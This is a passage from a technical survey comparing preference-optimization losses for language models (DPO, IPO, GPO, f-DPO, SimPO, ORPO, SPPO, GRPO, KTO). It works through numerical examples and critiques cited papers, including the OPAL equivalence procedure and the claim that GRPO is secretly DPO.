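The theorem also assumes that a minimum exists. Azar and colleagues state this assumption in their version for DPO, to exclude infinite rewards. When labels are unanimous, the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite margin, so the guarantee fails in exactly the case where DPO ignores its regularization.

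Some limits come from the margin itself, so they apply to every $f$. In the earlier example, the chosen response loses probability while the DPO loss stays the same, and the loss would also stay the same under any other function of the margin. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points this out for IPO, whose loss controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not how far each one has moved from the reference model.

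A difference of scores also can't represent every set of preferences, however large the model. For any three responses, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Wills and colleagues measure how far real preferences are from meeting this condition, using the log-odds that the logistic loss fits. Cyclic preferences violate it, but so can preferences with a consistent ranking. If 70% of judges prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model requires 84.5% to prefer A to C. If only 70% do, the ranking is still consistent, but DPO can't fit all three percentages. The squared loss has a similar limit, but would require 90%.

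### Restraint on the dataset's responses only

For small margins, a smooth $f$ is close to its second-order expansion:

$$f(z) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,z + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,z^2$$

The linear term rewards wide margins and the quadratic term penalizes them. IPO's loss has the same form, so early in training every smooth member of the family behaves like IPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $f''(0)/|f'(0)|$. That factor is 0.5 for the logistic and Savage losses and 1 for the exponential, squared and truncated quadratic losses. DPO at $\beta=2$ therefore starts out like IPO at $\beta=1$. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, and Tang and colleagues exclude it from this argument.

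An offline loss restrains the policy through its quadratic term. Tang and colleagues show that the KL divergence has the same gradient as this squared penalty, except that the KL gradient is averaged over responses sampled from the current policy and the offline gradient over responses in the dataset. A policy can therefore move towards responses missing from the dataset without increasing the offline penalty.

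Tang and colleagues demonstrate the gap between the offline penalty and the KL divergence with a toy reference distribution that has three peaks and a policy that is a shifted copy of it. The penalty had several local minima, some of them far from a shift of zero, so reducing it step by step need not reduce the KL divergence. In a summarization model trained with the squared loss, the two quantities moved together when $\beta$ was large but not when it was small. Where they moved together, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. Tang and colleagues call the variation in KL much more drastic, although both ranges span a factor of about a hundred.

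### Experiments with the family

The main experiments date from 2024 and used small T5 models on summarization. The appendix gives the policies' size as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another. In the first experiment, Tang and colleagues used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judgement, first to relabel the training pairs and later to compare each trained policy's summaries with those of a fixed, strong policy. They trained with each of the six losses for 20,000 steps, at a range of $\beta$ values and two learning rates, and evaluated every 2,000 steps.

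With every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were about equally high and came at similar KL divergences, but the best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and mostly about 10 for the others. At large $\beta$, the KL divergence was lowest with the squared and truncated quadratic losses, higher with the hinge loss, and highest with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses.

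Neither of the two theoretical arguments fully accounts for this ordering. Curvature at zero would group the exponential loss with the squared loss, but it behaved like the logistic loss, as its tail suggests. The tail argument, however, incorrectly groups the hinge loss with the squared and truncated quadratic losses.

The second experiment used the original human labels, and the language model PaLM-2 judged 2,000 summaries. Nearly all the losses did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, without the clear difference in the best $\beta$ seen in the first experiment. Their peak results were again similar, and they were roughly even in head-to-head comparisons at $\beta=0.1$. The first experiment therefore supports using $f$ to predict how much restraint a given $\beta$ provides, but the second gives that prediction little support. No $f$ produced clearly better summaries in either experiment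 once $\beta$ had been tuned.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied the same family when some training labels are flipped. Their theorem covers a simplified model with two possible one-token responses and prompts that form two clusters in the network's internal representation. If the clusters are tight and far apart and the dataset is large enough, the policy orders nearly all new pairs correctly, even when the share of flipped labels approaches one half.

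In this theorem, the choice of $f$ affects only how much training the guarantee covers. That amount is inversely proportional to the largest curvature of $f$, which is 0.25 for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss, so at equal $\beta$ the guarantee covers eight times as much training for DPO as for IPO. This doesn't mean IPO fails sooner, because the theorem doesn't cover what happens afterwards. The guarantee also applies only to the early phase of training, when the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The losses give very different weights to a badly misordered pair, but that difference may not matter this early.

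Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, IPO and SLiC on statements about AI behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. With all three losses, label noise reduced accuracy less for statements about willingness to make acausal trades, which the model's representation separates well, than for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, which it separates less well. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated less. Im and Li do not contrast the three losses. According to them, robustness to noise depends on how well the model separates the data, which none of the classifications considered so far includes.

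### Three unifications with similar names

GPO is easy to confuse with two other general frameworks that also contain DPO as a special case. Azar and colleagues derived IPO from an objective they call ΨPO:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the source of the dataset's responses, $p^*$ is the true probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function of that probability. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. If $\Psi$ is the identity function, which leaves the probability unchanged, the result is identity preference optimization (IPO).

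The log-odds and the identity weight improvements in win probability very differently. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. With the identity, the same increases add 0.1 and 0.009. Log-odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1, which is how unanimous preferences overwhelm the KL penalty.

IPO's squared loss follows from the identity. The optimal policy reweights the reference model by each response's average win rate, so at the optimum the difference between two responses' log-ratios equals the difference between their win rates divided by $\tau$. A squared error measures how far a policy is from satisfying this equation. The win rates are unknown, but Azar and colleagues prove that replacing their difference with the recorded label (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) doesn't move the minimum. Each stored pair is then counted once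 in each order, with a target of $1/\tau$ in one order and 0 in the other, so the average of the two targets, $1/(2\tau)$, minimizes the squared error.

Raheja and Pochhi call their unified framework ΨPO and credit it to Azar and colleagues, but the formula they give is GPO's. Their $\Psi$ is a convex function of the margin, and training minimizes it. This can't be the $\Psi$ that Azar and colleagues define, because they rule out decreasing functions and DPO's function in Raheja and Pochhi's version, $-\log\sigma(z)$, is decreasing. Raheja and Pochhi require convexity, and DPO's function in the original, the log-odds, is not convex. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* gives the original formula correctly. Raheja and Pochhi also list KTO and GRPO as special cases of ΨPO, but their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF. KTO doesn't use pairs, so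 it has no margin to apply the function to.

The third framework, f-DPO, comes from *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) and changes the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. The $f$ in its name is the convex function that defines an f-divergence, written $\varphi$ here to keep it apart from GPO's $f$:

$$D_\varphi(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\varphi(u(y))\big], \qquad u(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

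Solving the RLHF objective with this penalty gives a reward of $\beta\varphi'(u)$ plus a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt. That term cancels in the margin, as the partition function did in the derivation of DPO, so the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\varphi'(u_w)-\beta\varphi'(u_l)\big)$. For the usual KL penalty, called reverse KL in this literature, $\varphi(u)=u\log u$ and the loss reduces to DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the substitution correctly in words, but its formula omits the logistic function and $\beta$, so that formula doesn't reduce to DPO.

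For forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, $\varphi'(u)=-1/u$. Doubling a response's initial probability raises its score by $0.5\beta$ and halving it lowers the score by $\beta$, compared with $0.69\beta$ in both directions for reverse KL. The chosen response's forward-KL score cannot rise more than $\beta$ above its initial value, however likely the response becomes, so a margin wider than $\beta$ requires making the rejected response less likely.

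Liu and colleagues list forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and α-divergences among those tested with f-DPO. *Beyond Reverse KL* reports that reverse KL usually gave the best alignment but less varied outputs, and that other divergences balanced alignment and variety differently.

| Framework | What varies | Where it acts | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | $f$ | On the margin, in the loss | Logistic | Squared |
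| ΨPO | $\Psi$ | On the preference probability, in the objective | Log-odds, under Bradley-Terry | Identity |
| f-DPO | Divergence | On the penalty, and through it the score | Reverse KL | Not included |

### The score inside the margin

f-DPO keeps the logistic function and changes what goes into it. Other methods do the same more drastically, by removing the reference model from the score.

SimPO (simple preference optimization) scores a response by its average log-probability per token, scaled by $\beta$, or $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the margin before applying the logistic loss. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) converts the same per-token average, without the $\beta$, into a probability $p=\exp\big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$. It scores the response by its log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and adds a supervised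 term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response.

In the worked example for DPO, the chosen response had log-probability −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference model, and the rejected response had −45 and −44. Suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 30. For SimPO, take the illustrative values $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$.

| Method | Chosen score | Rejected score | Value inside the logistic loss | Weight on the pair |
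|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| SimPO | −4 | −3 | −2 | 0.88 |
| ORPO | −1.85 | −1.25 | −0.61 | 0.65 |

DPO already ranks this pair correctly. SimPO and ORPO rank it in the wrong order, because the longer rejected response has more probable tokens on average, and they give the pair a higher weight. All three apply the same logistic function, so the difference comes entirely from the score.

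The order reverses only when the reference model is removed and the scores are also divided by length. Removing only the reference model would make the scores proportional to −40 and −45. Keeping it and dividing by length would make them proportional to 2/20 and −1/30. The chosen response scores higher in both cases.

Changing the score also takes a method outside the scope of Tang and colleagues' theorem. The proof relies on the formula that connects a reward to the ratio between the policy and the reference model, and SimPO and ORPO do not use that ratio.

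### Splitting methods into components

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, tried to catalogue everything that DPO's descendants had changed. They arrived at seven components:

- length normalization, which divides the score by the number of tokens
- the link function, their name for GPO's $f$
- home advantage, the constant $\gamma$ that SimPO subtracts
- the reference policy
- contextual scaling, which lets the strength of $\beta$ vary with the prompt
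- rejection sampling, which corrects the distribution of the training responses
- a supervised term that imitates the chosen response

None of the methods in this extract from their table uses rejection sampling.

| Method | Length normalization | Link function | Home advantage | Reference policy | Contextual scaling | Supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | Logistic | No | Starting model | No | No |
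| IPO | No | Squared | No | Starting model | No | No |
| SLiC-HF | No | Hinge | No | Starting model | No | Yes |
| ORPO | Yes | Logistic | No | None | Implicit | Yes |
| SimPO | Yes | Logistic | Yes | None | No | No |
| RainbowPO | Yes | Logistic | No | Mixed | Yes | No |

Zhao and colleagues show that ORPO's preference term, though it looks unlike anything in DPO, is closely bounded above by a reference-free DPO loss with length normalization, in which the factor $1/(1-p)$ for the rejected response acts as $\beta$. ORPO therefore already contained the length normalization that SimPO later made prominent, a connection that Zhao and colleagues say the literature had missed.

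They judged four of the seven components effective and combined three of them in a new method, RainbowPO. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 51.7%. The score is a win rate, judged by a language model and corrected for that model's bias toward long answers. The gain comes from the whole package, including adjusted training settings, so it doesn't show what any one component would do elsewhere. In separate searches for the best settings of DPO and IPO, the logistic link did better than the squared one on the same benchmark, whereas Tang and colleagues had found the two closer on summarization.

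$\gamma$ fits under three of the headings, although Zhao and colleagues describe the components as mathematically orthogonal. Subtracting $\gamma$ from the margin turns $f(z)$ into $f(z-\gamma)$, which is another link function. With the logistic loss and $\gamma=1$, the slope at zero changes from −0.50 to −0.73. Zhao and colleagues also write that SLiC, IPO and ORPO contain a term of this kind, although their table lists no home advantage for those methods.

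Adding $\gamma$ to ordinary DPO made performance fall steadily as $\gamma$ grew, which prompted a different explanation of why it helps SimPO. The suggestion is that $\gamma$ can be read as a hidden reference policy that favours the chosen response over the rejected one by the same amount per token in every pair. Putting that policy into length-normalized DPO gives SimPO's loss exactly. The table could therefore list SimPO as reference-free, because its code uses no reference model, or as having a reference policy, because its loss can be derived from one.

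## Testing whether two methods optimize the same objective

A table of components can describe one loss in two ways, as it does for SimPO. Two papers can also derive the same loss from different starting points. *OPAL* (Gaikwad, 2025), revised in 2026 as *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proposes a procedure for finding such duplicates. For each method, the procedure should return either a canonical form, which all equivalent methods share, or a witness, which is a small numerical example proving that the method has no canonical form.

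### From a loss to a canonical form

The first step is to write the loss as a function of a margin between two responses, then break it into three kinds of operation:

- **Add** changes each response's score by some amount $\phi(y)$, which changes the margin between $y$ and $z$ by $\phi(y)-\phi(z)$.
- **Reweight** multiplies the margin by a positive weight.
- **Link** applies a function to the margin, as GPO does with its $f$.

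The method must then meet three conditions. Its margins must be transitive, meaning that each is a difference between two scores, so they add up to zero around any cycle of responses. Its weights must be pair-independent, meaning that they may vary with the prompt but not with the two responses. Its link must be monotone, either always increasing or always decreasing.

Gaikwad calls a method that meets all three conditions reducible. Its operations merge into one of each kind, which gives the canonical form

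$$\mathrm{Add}[\Phi]\circ\mathrm{Reweight}[s(x)]\circ\mathrm{Link}[g]$$

$\Phi$ is the response's total score, shifted so that the scores for a prompt average zero. The shift doesn't change the margins, because a constant added to every score cancels. A hash, a short code computed from the form, makes comparison quick.

DPO passes easily. If three responses have DPO scores of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, the margins around the cycle are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3, which add up to zero. The loss has no explicit weights, and the logistic link always decreases. Subtracting the average score of 0.2 gives centred scores of 0, −0.3 and 0.3.

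Nobody can average over every possible text, so a program can't hash the scores directly. The 2025 version instead hashes a standardized description of the method, which someone has to write, and any mistake in the description carries over to the result. That version also requires the reference term to be the same for every prompt. DPO's reference term varies with the prompt, but the paper's example enters it as a fixed 0.10, so DPO passes. The revision solves this problem by including the reference model's log-probability in each response's score.

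### The witness against GRPO

GRPO fails the pair-independence condition, according to Gaikwad. The counterexample has four responses, a, b, c and d, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2.

| Group | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Coefficient of a | Coefficient of b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| a, b, c, d | 0.425 | 0.438 | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

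(Gaikwad rounds the second standard deviation to 0.45 and gets a difference of 0.89.) Adding c and d to the group more than halves the difference between a and b, although neither response has changed.

The table lists gradient coefficients, whereas DPO's margin is a difference between the policy's scores. DPO's gradient coefficients also vary between pairs at the same prompt, so if the condition applied to these coefficients, DPO would fail it too. However, DPO's coefficient for a pair depends only on that pair and the current policy, while GRPO's also depends on what else the policy sampled.

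This dependence comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, gives a and b a difference of 0.4 in both groups. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others in the group, so the difference between a and b is 0.8 in the group of two and 0.53 in the group of four. At a fixed group size, the other responses don't affect this difference, and a training run normally uses one group size throughout. Gaikwad's classification of RLOO as irreducible is therefore doubtful.

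### Results for 33 methods

Gaikwad applied the procedure to 33 methods, including some older losses for ranking items in a list.

| Result | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible | 25 | DPO, SPPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, ListNet |
| Irreducible, weights depend on the group | 2 | GRPO, RLOO |
| Irreducible, weights depend on the pair | 3 | KTO, WPO, BCO |
| Outside the framework | 3 | PPO-based RLHF, ReMax, RTO |

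The 25 reducible methods have 14 canonical forms, and ten of the methods, counting DPO, share DPO's form. Gaikwad concludes that much of the field's variety comes from rephrasing a small set of objectives. But most of the duplication is among those ten methods. The other 15 have 13 forms between them, so at least 11 of them have a form that no other method shares.

The three methods in the table's last row work on single tokens or whole sampled responses. They have no pairwise margin, so the procedure can't be applied to them, and their place in that row doesn't show that they differ from DPO. The 2025 version even converted PPO-based RLHF into DPO by assuming a fixed reference. The paper also lists KTO as a pairwise method, although it trains on single responses.

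### Whether the link function counts

Under the paper's definition, equivalent methods produce the same preference ordering and agree on the sign of every margin. A monotone link can't change an ordering, so the link shouldn't matter. But the canonical form includes the link, and the paper's theorem requires the whole form to match. An appendix discusses methods that are in the same class but have different links.

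Gaikwad places IPO in a separate class from DPO. The two methods use the same scores and neither has explicit weights, so only the link can separate them. But IPO appears to fail the monotone condition, because its squared loss falls until the margin reaches the target and then rises. Calling the square a final loss instead of a link doesn't solve this, because Gaikwad's proof merges the final loss into the link. If the final loss didn't count at all, IPO would belong in DPO's class.

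The proof also assumes that two methods have the same canonical scores if their margins have the same signs. DPO at $\beta=0.1$ and DPO at $\beta=1$ are a counterexample. Their margins always have the same sign, but their scores differ by a factor of ten, and so do the log-ratios at their optima.

Ordering is a weak criterion even at the optimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies DPO with a fixed list of possible responses, where response $j$ appears in the training data with probability $\mu_j$. Setting the derivative of DPO's loss to zero gives, for every response $i$,

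$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)=\sum_j \mu_j\,P_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the DPO score of response $i$ at the optimum, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$. The right side is the average win rate of response $i$. The left side increases with $\theta_i$, so a response with a higher win rate gets a higher score. IPO's optimal scores also increase with the average win rate, so the two methods rank the responses identically, though they can assign them very different probabilities.

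Gaikwad also claims that two losses with the same scores and strictly increasing links have gradients of the same sign, and therefore the same stationary points. The argument is that the gradient's direction depends only on which margins are positive, but this fails when pairs compete. Suppose two pairs have margins of −3 and 0, and any update that widens one margin narrows the other by the same amount. The logistic and Savage losses are both strictly monotone, but they move the policy in opposite directions. The logistic loss gives the pairs weights of 0.95 and 0.50, so it widens the first margin, while the Savage loss gives them 0.09 and 0.25, so it widens the second.

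### Where the responses come from

The canonical form doesn't include the source of the responses, so DPO and online DPO are in the same class. The source can still affect DPO's optimum unless preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and every response can appear in the data.

Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 90%. These percentages don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which implies that if A usually beats B, A should beat C more often than B does.

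| Share of A, B and C in the data | Average win rate of A | of B | of C | Highest DPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 55% | 60% | 35% | B |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 55% | 49.5% | 29.75% | A |

B does well when the data contain many examples of C, which it beats easily. As an online policy learns to avoid C, the data it generates become more like the second row, so the same loss can come to favour a different response.

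### Why SPPO doesn't belong with DPO

Gaikwad's main worked example is self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which has the same hash as DPO. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) derives SPPO from a game in which two policies each try to produce the preferred response. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can raise its win rate while the other stays the same.

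In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates several responses to a prompt, and a preference model estimates each response's win rate $\hat{P}$ against that policy. The next policy minimizes the average of

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\left(\hat{P}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* prints this formula with the square on the last bracket only, which must be a misprint.)

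Each term in Wu, Sun and colleagues' objective contains only one response's log-probability. They say the objective "does not rely on pairwise comparisons" and contrast it with DPO and IPO. Gaikwad describes it as "still based on Bradley-Terry comparisons between response pairs" and writes it with DPO's margin, so it gets the same hash as DPO.

SPPO's published loss isn't a function of the margin. With $\eta=1$ and win rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the targets for the two log-ratios are 0.3 and −0.3, and a policy that meets both has zero loss. Lowering both log-ratios by 1 leaves the margin at 0.6, so DPO's loss doesn't change, but SPPO's loss rises from 0 to 1 on each response. SPPO therefore fails at the first step of the procedure, before the three conditions apply.

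Among the pairwise methods, SPPO is closer to IPO. Subtracting one SPPO target from another shows that, when the targets are met, the difference between two responses' log-ratios is $\eta$ times the difference between their win rates. The same relationship holds at IPO's optimum with $1/\tau$ in place of $\eta$, except that IPO's win rates are against the dataset's responses, while SPPO's are against the current policy. Gaikwad's classification instead groups SPPO with DPO and puts IPO on its own.

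The error matters in practice because Gaikwad tells readers that switching from DPO to SPPO doesn't change the optimization target. Standard DPO keeps its reference model fixed, while SPPO replaces its reference with the latest policy after every round. *RSPO* (2025) warns that several rounds of SPPO can take the policy far from the original model, where the preference model may be inaccurate. However, Wu, Sun and colleagues report that repeated rounds of DPO or IPO tended to reduce performance on other benchmarks as the policy optimized the preference model's score, while SPPO kept improving. They invented SPPO, so their comparison needs independent confirmation.

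A method's class can depend on whether one describes its theory or the version someone ran. Wu, Sun and colleagues note that Direct Nash Optimization, for example, has its own loss in theory but uses DPO's loss in practice.

### The case that GRPO is secretly DPO

*It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict Gaikwad's result for GRPO, although Gaikwad cites it as support.

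They consider tasks where a program marks each answer correct (1) or wrong (0). If a share $\hat{p}$ of the group is correct, GRPO's objective for the prompt becomes

$$\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}\;\big(\bar\rho^{+}-\bar\rho^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar\rho^{+}$ and $\bar\rho^{-}$ are averages over the correct and wrong responses. Each average is of the clipped ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated it. With one correct answer out of four, the factor in front is 0.43.

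Wu, Ma and colleagues call a loss contrastive if its gradient has a term for positive responses minus a term for negative ones. DPO contrasts one positive response with one negative response, and GRPO contrasts all the correct responses in a group with all the wrong ones. The researchers conclude that DPO and GRPO optimize the same underlying objective.

The formula is sound, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives it independently. But the conclusion depends on a definition that leaves the coefficients in both terms open, so KTO also fits, as does supervised fine-tuning if the negative coefficients are zero. The argument also omits GRPO's KL penalty, on the grounds that it doesn't alter the core behaviour.

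*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves more specifically that GRPO's gradient has the same form as DPO's when rewards are binary, updates are at the level of whole responses, and there is no clipping. GRPO's gradient is then a sum over all pairs of one correct and one wrong response, each with a positive weight. In a group of $K$ responses with $m$ correct and $n$ wrong, each pair's weight is $1/(K\sqrt{mn})$. For a group of four, the weight is 0.144 if one response is correct and 0.125 if two are.

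The same formula supports Gaikwad, since the weight of a pair depends on the rest of the group. The papers disagree mainly about whether differences in the weights matter. These differences do affect training, since the logistic and Savage losses also differ only in their positive weights, and they move the policy in opposite directions in the example above.

GRPO is most similar to DPO when it samples two answers per prompt, a setting that Wu, Ma and colleagues call 2-GRPO. It then learns only from pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, using coefficients of +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one. If online DPO trains on the same pair, its margin is 0 at the first update, and both methods change the policy in the same direction when the answers are equally long. When the lengths differ, the directions do too, because only GRPO averages over tokens. Once the margin reaches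 3, DPO's weight on the pair has fallen to about a tenth of its starting value, while 2-GRPO's weight is unchanged, apart from clipping. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls 2-GRPO "essentially a DPO-style contrastive loss" without mentioning this difference.

Whether two methods have the same optimum can depend on the preference data. If a program always prefers correct answers to wrong ones, DPO's loss pushes the policy towards giving only correct answers, as GRPO does without a KL penalty. The optima differ when the labels sometimes favour the lower-reward response. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference model. GRPO without a KL penalty pushes the probability of the first towards 100%, while DPO at $\beta=1$, trained on Bradley-Terry preferences for those rewards, stops at 73%.

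### What the group-size experiments test

Wu, Ma and colleagues also argue that group size affects only the noise in the gradient, but one of their own propositions contradicts this. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the expected coefficient of a response with reward $r$ is $r-p$ in groups of two, but $(r-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in very large groups.

The extra factor changes the objective. Ignoring clipping and the averaging over tokens, the average 2-GRPO update follows the gradient of the success rate $p$, whereas large groups follow that of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the arcsine objective to the division by the standard deviation. Both objectives are highest at $p=1$, so the difference may not matter much for a single prompt. It can matter across prompts, because they share the model's parameters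 and the two objectives weight them differently. Large groups weight the gradient of $p$ five times as heavily for a prompt with a 1% success rate as for one with a 50% success rate, whereas 2-GRPO weights them equally.

Wu, Ma and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using groups of 2 or 16 responses. Every update used 512 responses, and the learning rate was eight times as high for groups of two. Training with groups of two reached 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with one eighth as many responses in total and 21% of the training time. Individual results varied. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.8 points higher with groups of two after training on one dataset and 4.9 points lower after training on another.

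None of these runs used DPO, so they can't show that GRPO behaves like it. Ordinary reinforcement learning theory also predicts that groups of two can work, because their average update moves the model toward a higher success rate. The results are good evidence that small groups are efficient in this setting. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) qualifies this with results from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K. With groups of 2, 4 and 8, each gradient step moved the parameters in only about two directions, but the model still learned faster with larger groups.

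### What equality implies about trained models

If two methods have exactly the same loss, including the link and all coefficients, and train on the same responses, their gradients are equal at every step. With the same starting model and optimizer, they produce the same trained model, apart from randomness and rounding. An experiment comparing them would waste computing time, so a procedure that reliably found such cases would be valuable.

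Gaikwad's classes don't guarantee that two methods optimize the same objective. Gaikwad warns that equivalent methods can have gradients of different sizes and converge to different parameters, which may happen if their links differ. But Gaikwad also says that they share a global optimum, and advises choosing among them for numerical stability and ease of implementation, without expecting different final performance. That advice is safe only for methods whose full losses match.

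Agreement on the signs of the margins is also weak evidence of what a policy will generate. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can have zero IPO loss and still rank pairs wrongly. At $\tau=0.1$, IPO trains the policy to raise the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 relative to that of the rejected one. If the rejected response's log-probability was 10 higher than the chosen one's under the reference model, it is still 5 higher under a policy that meets this target exactly. The margin is positive, but the policy is about 150 times as likely to generate the rejected response.

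Methods with different canonical forms can still produce similar results. The six losses that Tang and colleagues compared have different forms if the link is treated as part of the form, but their best summaries were about equally good once $\beta$ had been tuned.

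## Sorting by feedback: pairs, lists and single responses

Surveys often sort preference optimization methods into pointwise, pairwise and listwise, but these words can describe either the data or the loss. The data may be single labelled responses, preference pairs or rankings of several responses. The loss may use each response's score separately, or only the differences between scores. Gao and colleagues sort methods by their data, as does *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*. That paper puts KTO under "cardinal" feedback, meaning absolute judgements of a response, and treats listwise losses as an extension of pairwise ones. This leaves it unclear where to put the several existing methods that take pairs but score each response separately.

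| Data | Loss uses only differences between scores | Loss scores each response separately |
|---|---|---|
| Single labelled responses | Impossible | KTO |
| Preference pairs | DPO, online DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO | NCA, APO-Zero, ASFT |
| Rankings | Plackett-Luce, LiPO | Possible, for example by labelling the top response good and the rest bad |

Cal-DPO takes pairs and combines both forms of loss.

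Richer data can be converted into simpler data. A ranking of $m$ responses contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and a pair can be split into one good and one bad response. Single responses to different prompts can't be combined into pairs or rankings. Splitting a pair also assumes that the rejected response is bad, when it may be perfectly good and only slightly worse than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who trained KTO on split pairs, call this assumption naive.

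### KTO's loss

Write $s(x,y)=\beta\log\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$ for a response's score, as in DPO. KTO assigns each response a value:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(s(x,y)-\beta z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta z_0-s(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled bad}\end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

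The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight good and bad responses respectively, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same loss for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps.

In the worked example for DPO, $\beta$ was 0.1 and the two scores were 0.2 and −0.1. Suppose $z_0=1$ and both constants are 1. If the first response is labelled "good", its value is σ(0.1) ≈ 0.52 and its loss is 0.48. If the second is labelled "bad", its value is σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55 and its loss is 0.45. Neither calculation uses the other response, so the two responses could answer different prompts.

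The reference point $z_0$ discourages the policy from raising the scores of good responses by moving away from the reference model indiscriminately, because $z_0$ would rise as well and cancel the gain. Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched responses, and replaces a negative average with zero. If the log-ratios are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9, the estimate is 0.4. KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes gradients. Because $z_0$ is estimated from the batch, a response's weight depends slightly on the rest of the batch, although the loss doesn't require paired responses.

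The loss is steepest where the score equals $\beta z_0$. With $\lambda=1$, its slope is 0.25 there and 0.045 at a distance of 3 in either direction. A good response with a very low score therefore has little influence on training, much like a badly misordered pair under the Savage loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as protection against wrong labels, but they warn that KTO may also ignore difficult, correctly labelled examples.

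The same shape also matters when people disagree. Suppose 60% of raters label a response good and 40% label it bad. With $u=s-\beta z_0$ and both constants equal to 1, the average loss is $0.6\,(1-\sigma(u))+0.4\,\sigma(u)=0.6-0.2\,\sigma(u)$. This keeps falling as $u$ grows, so KTO keeps raising the score as it would if everyone agreed, but more weakly. When 60% of judges prefer one response, DPO stops increasing the margin at 0.41.

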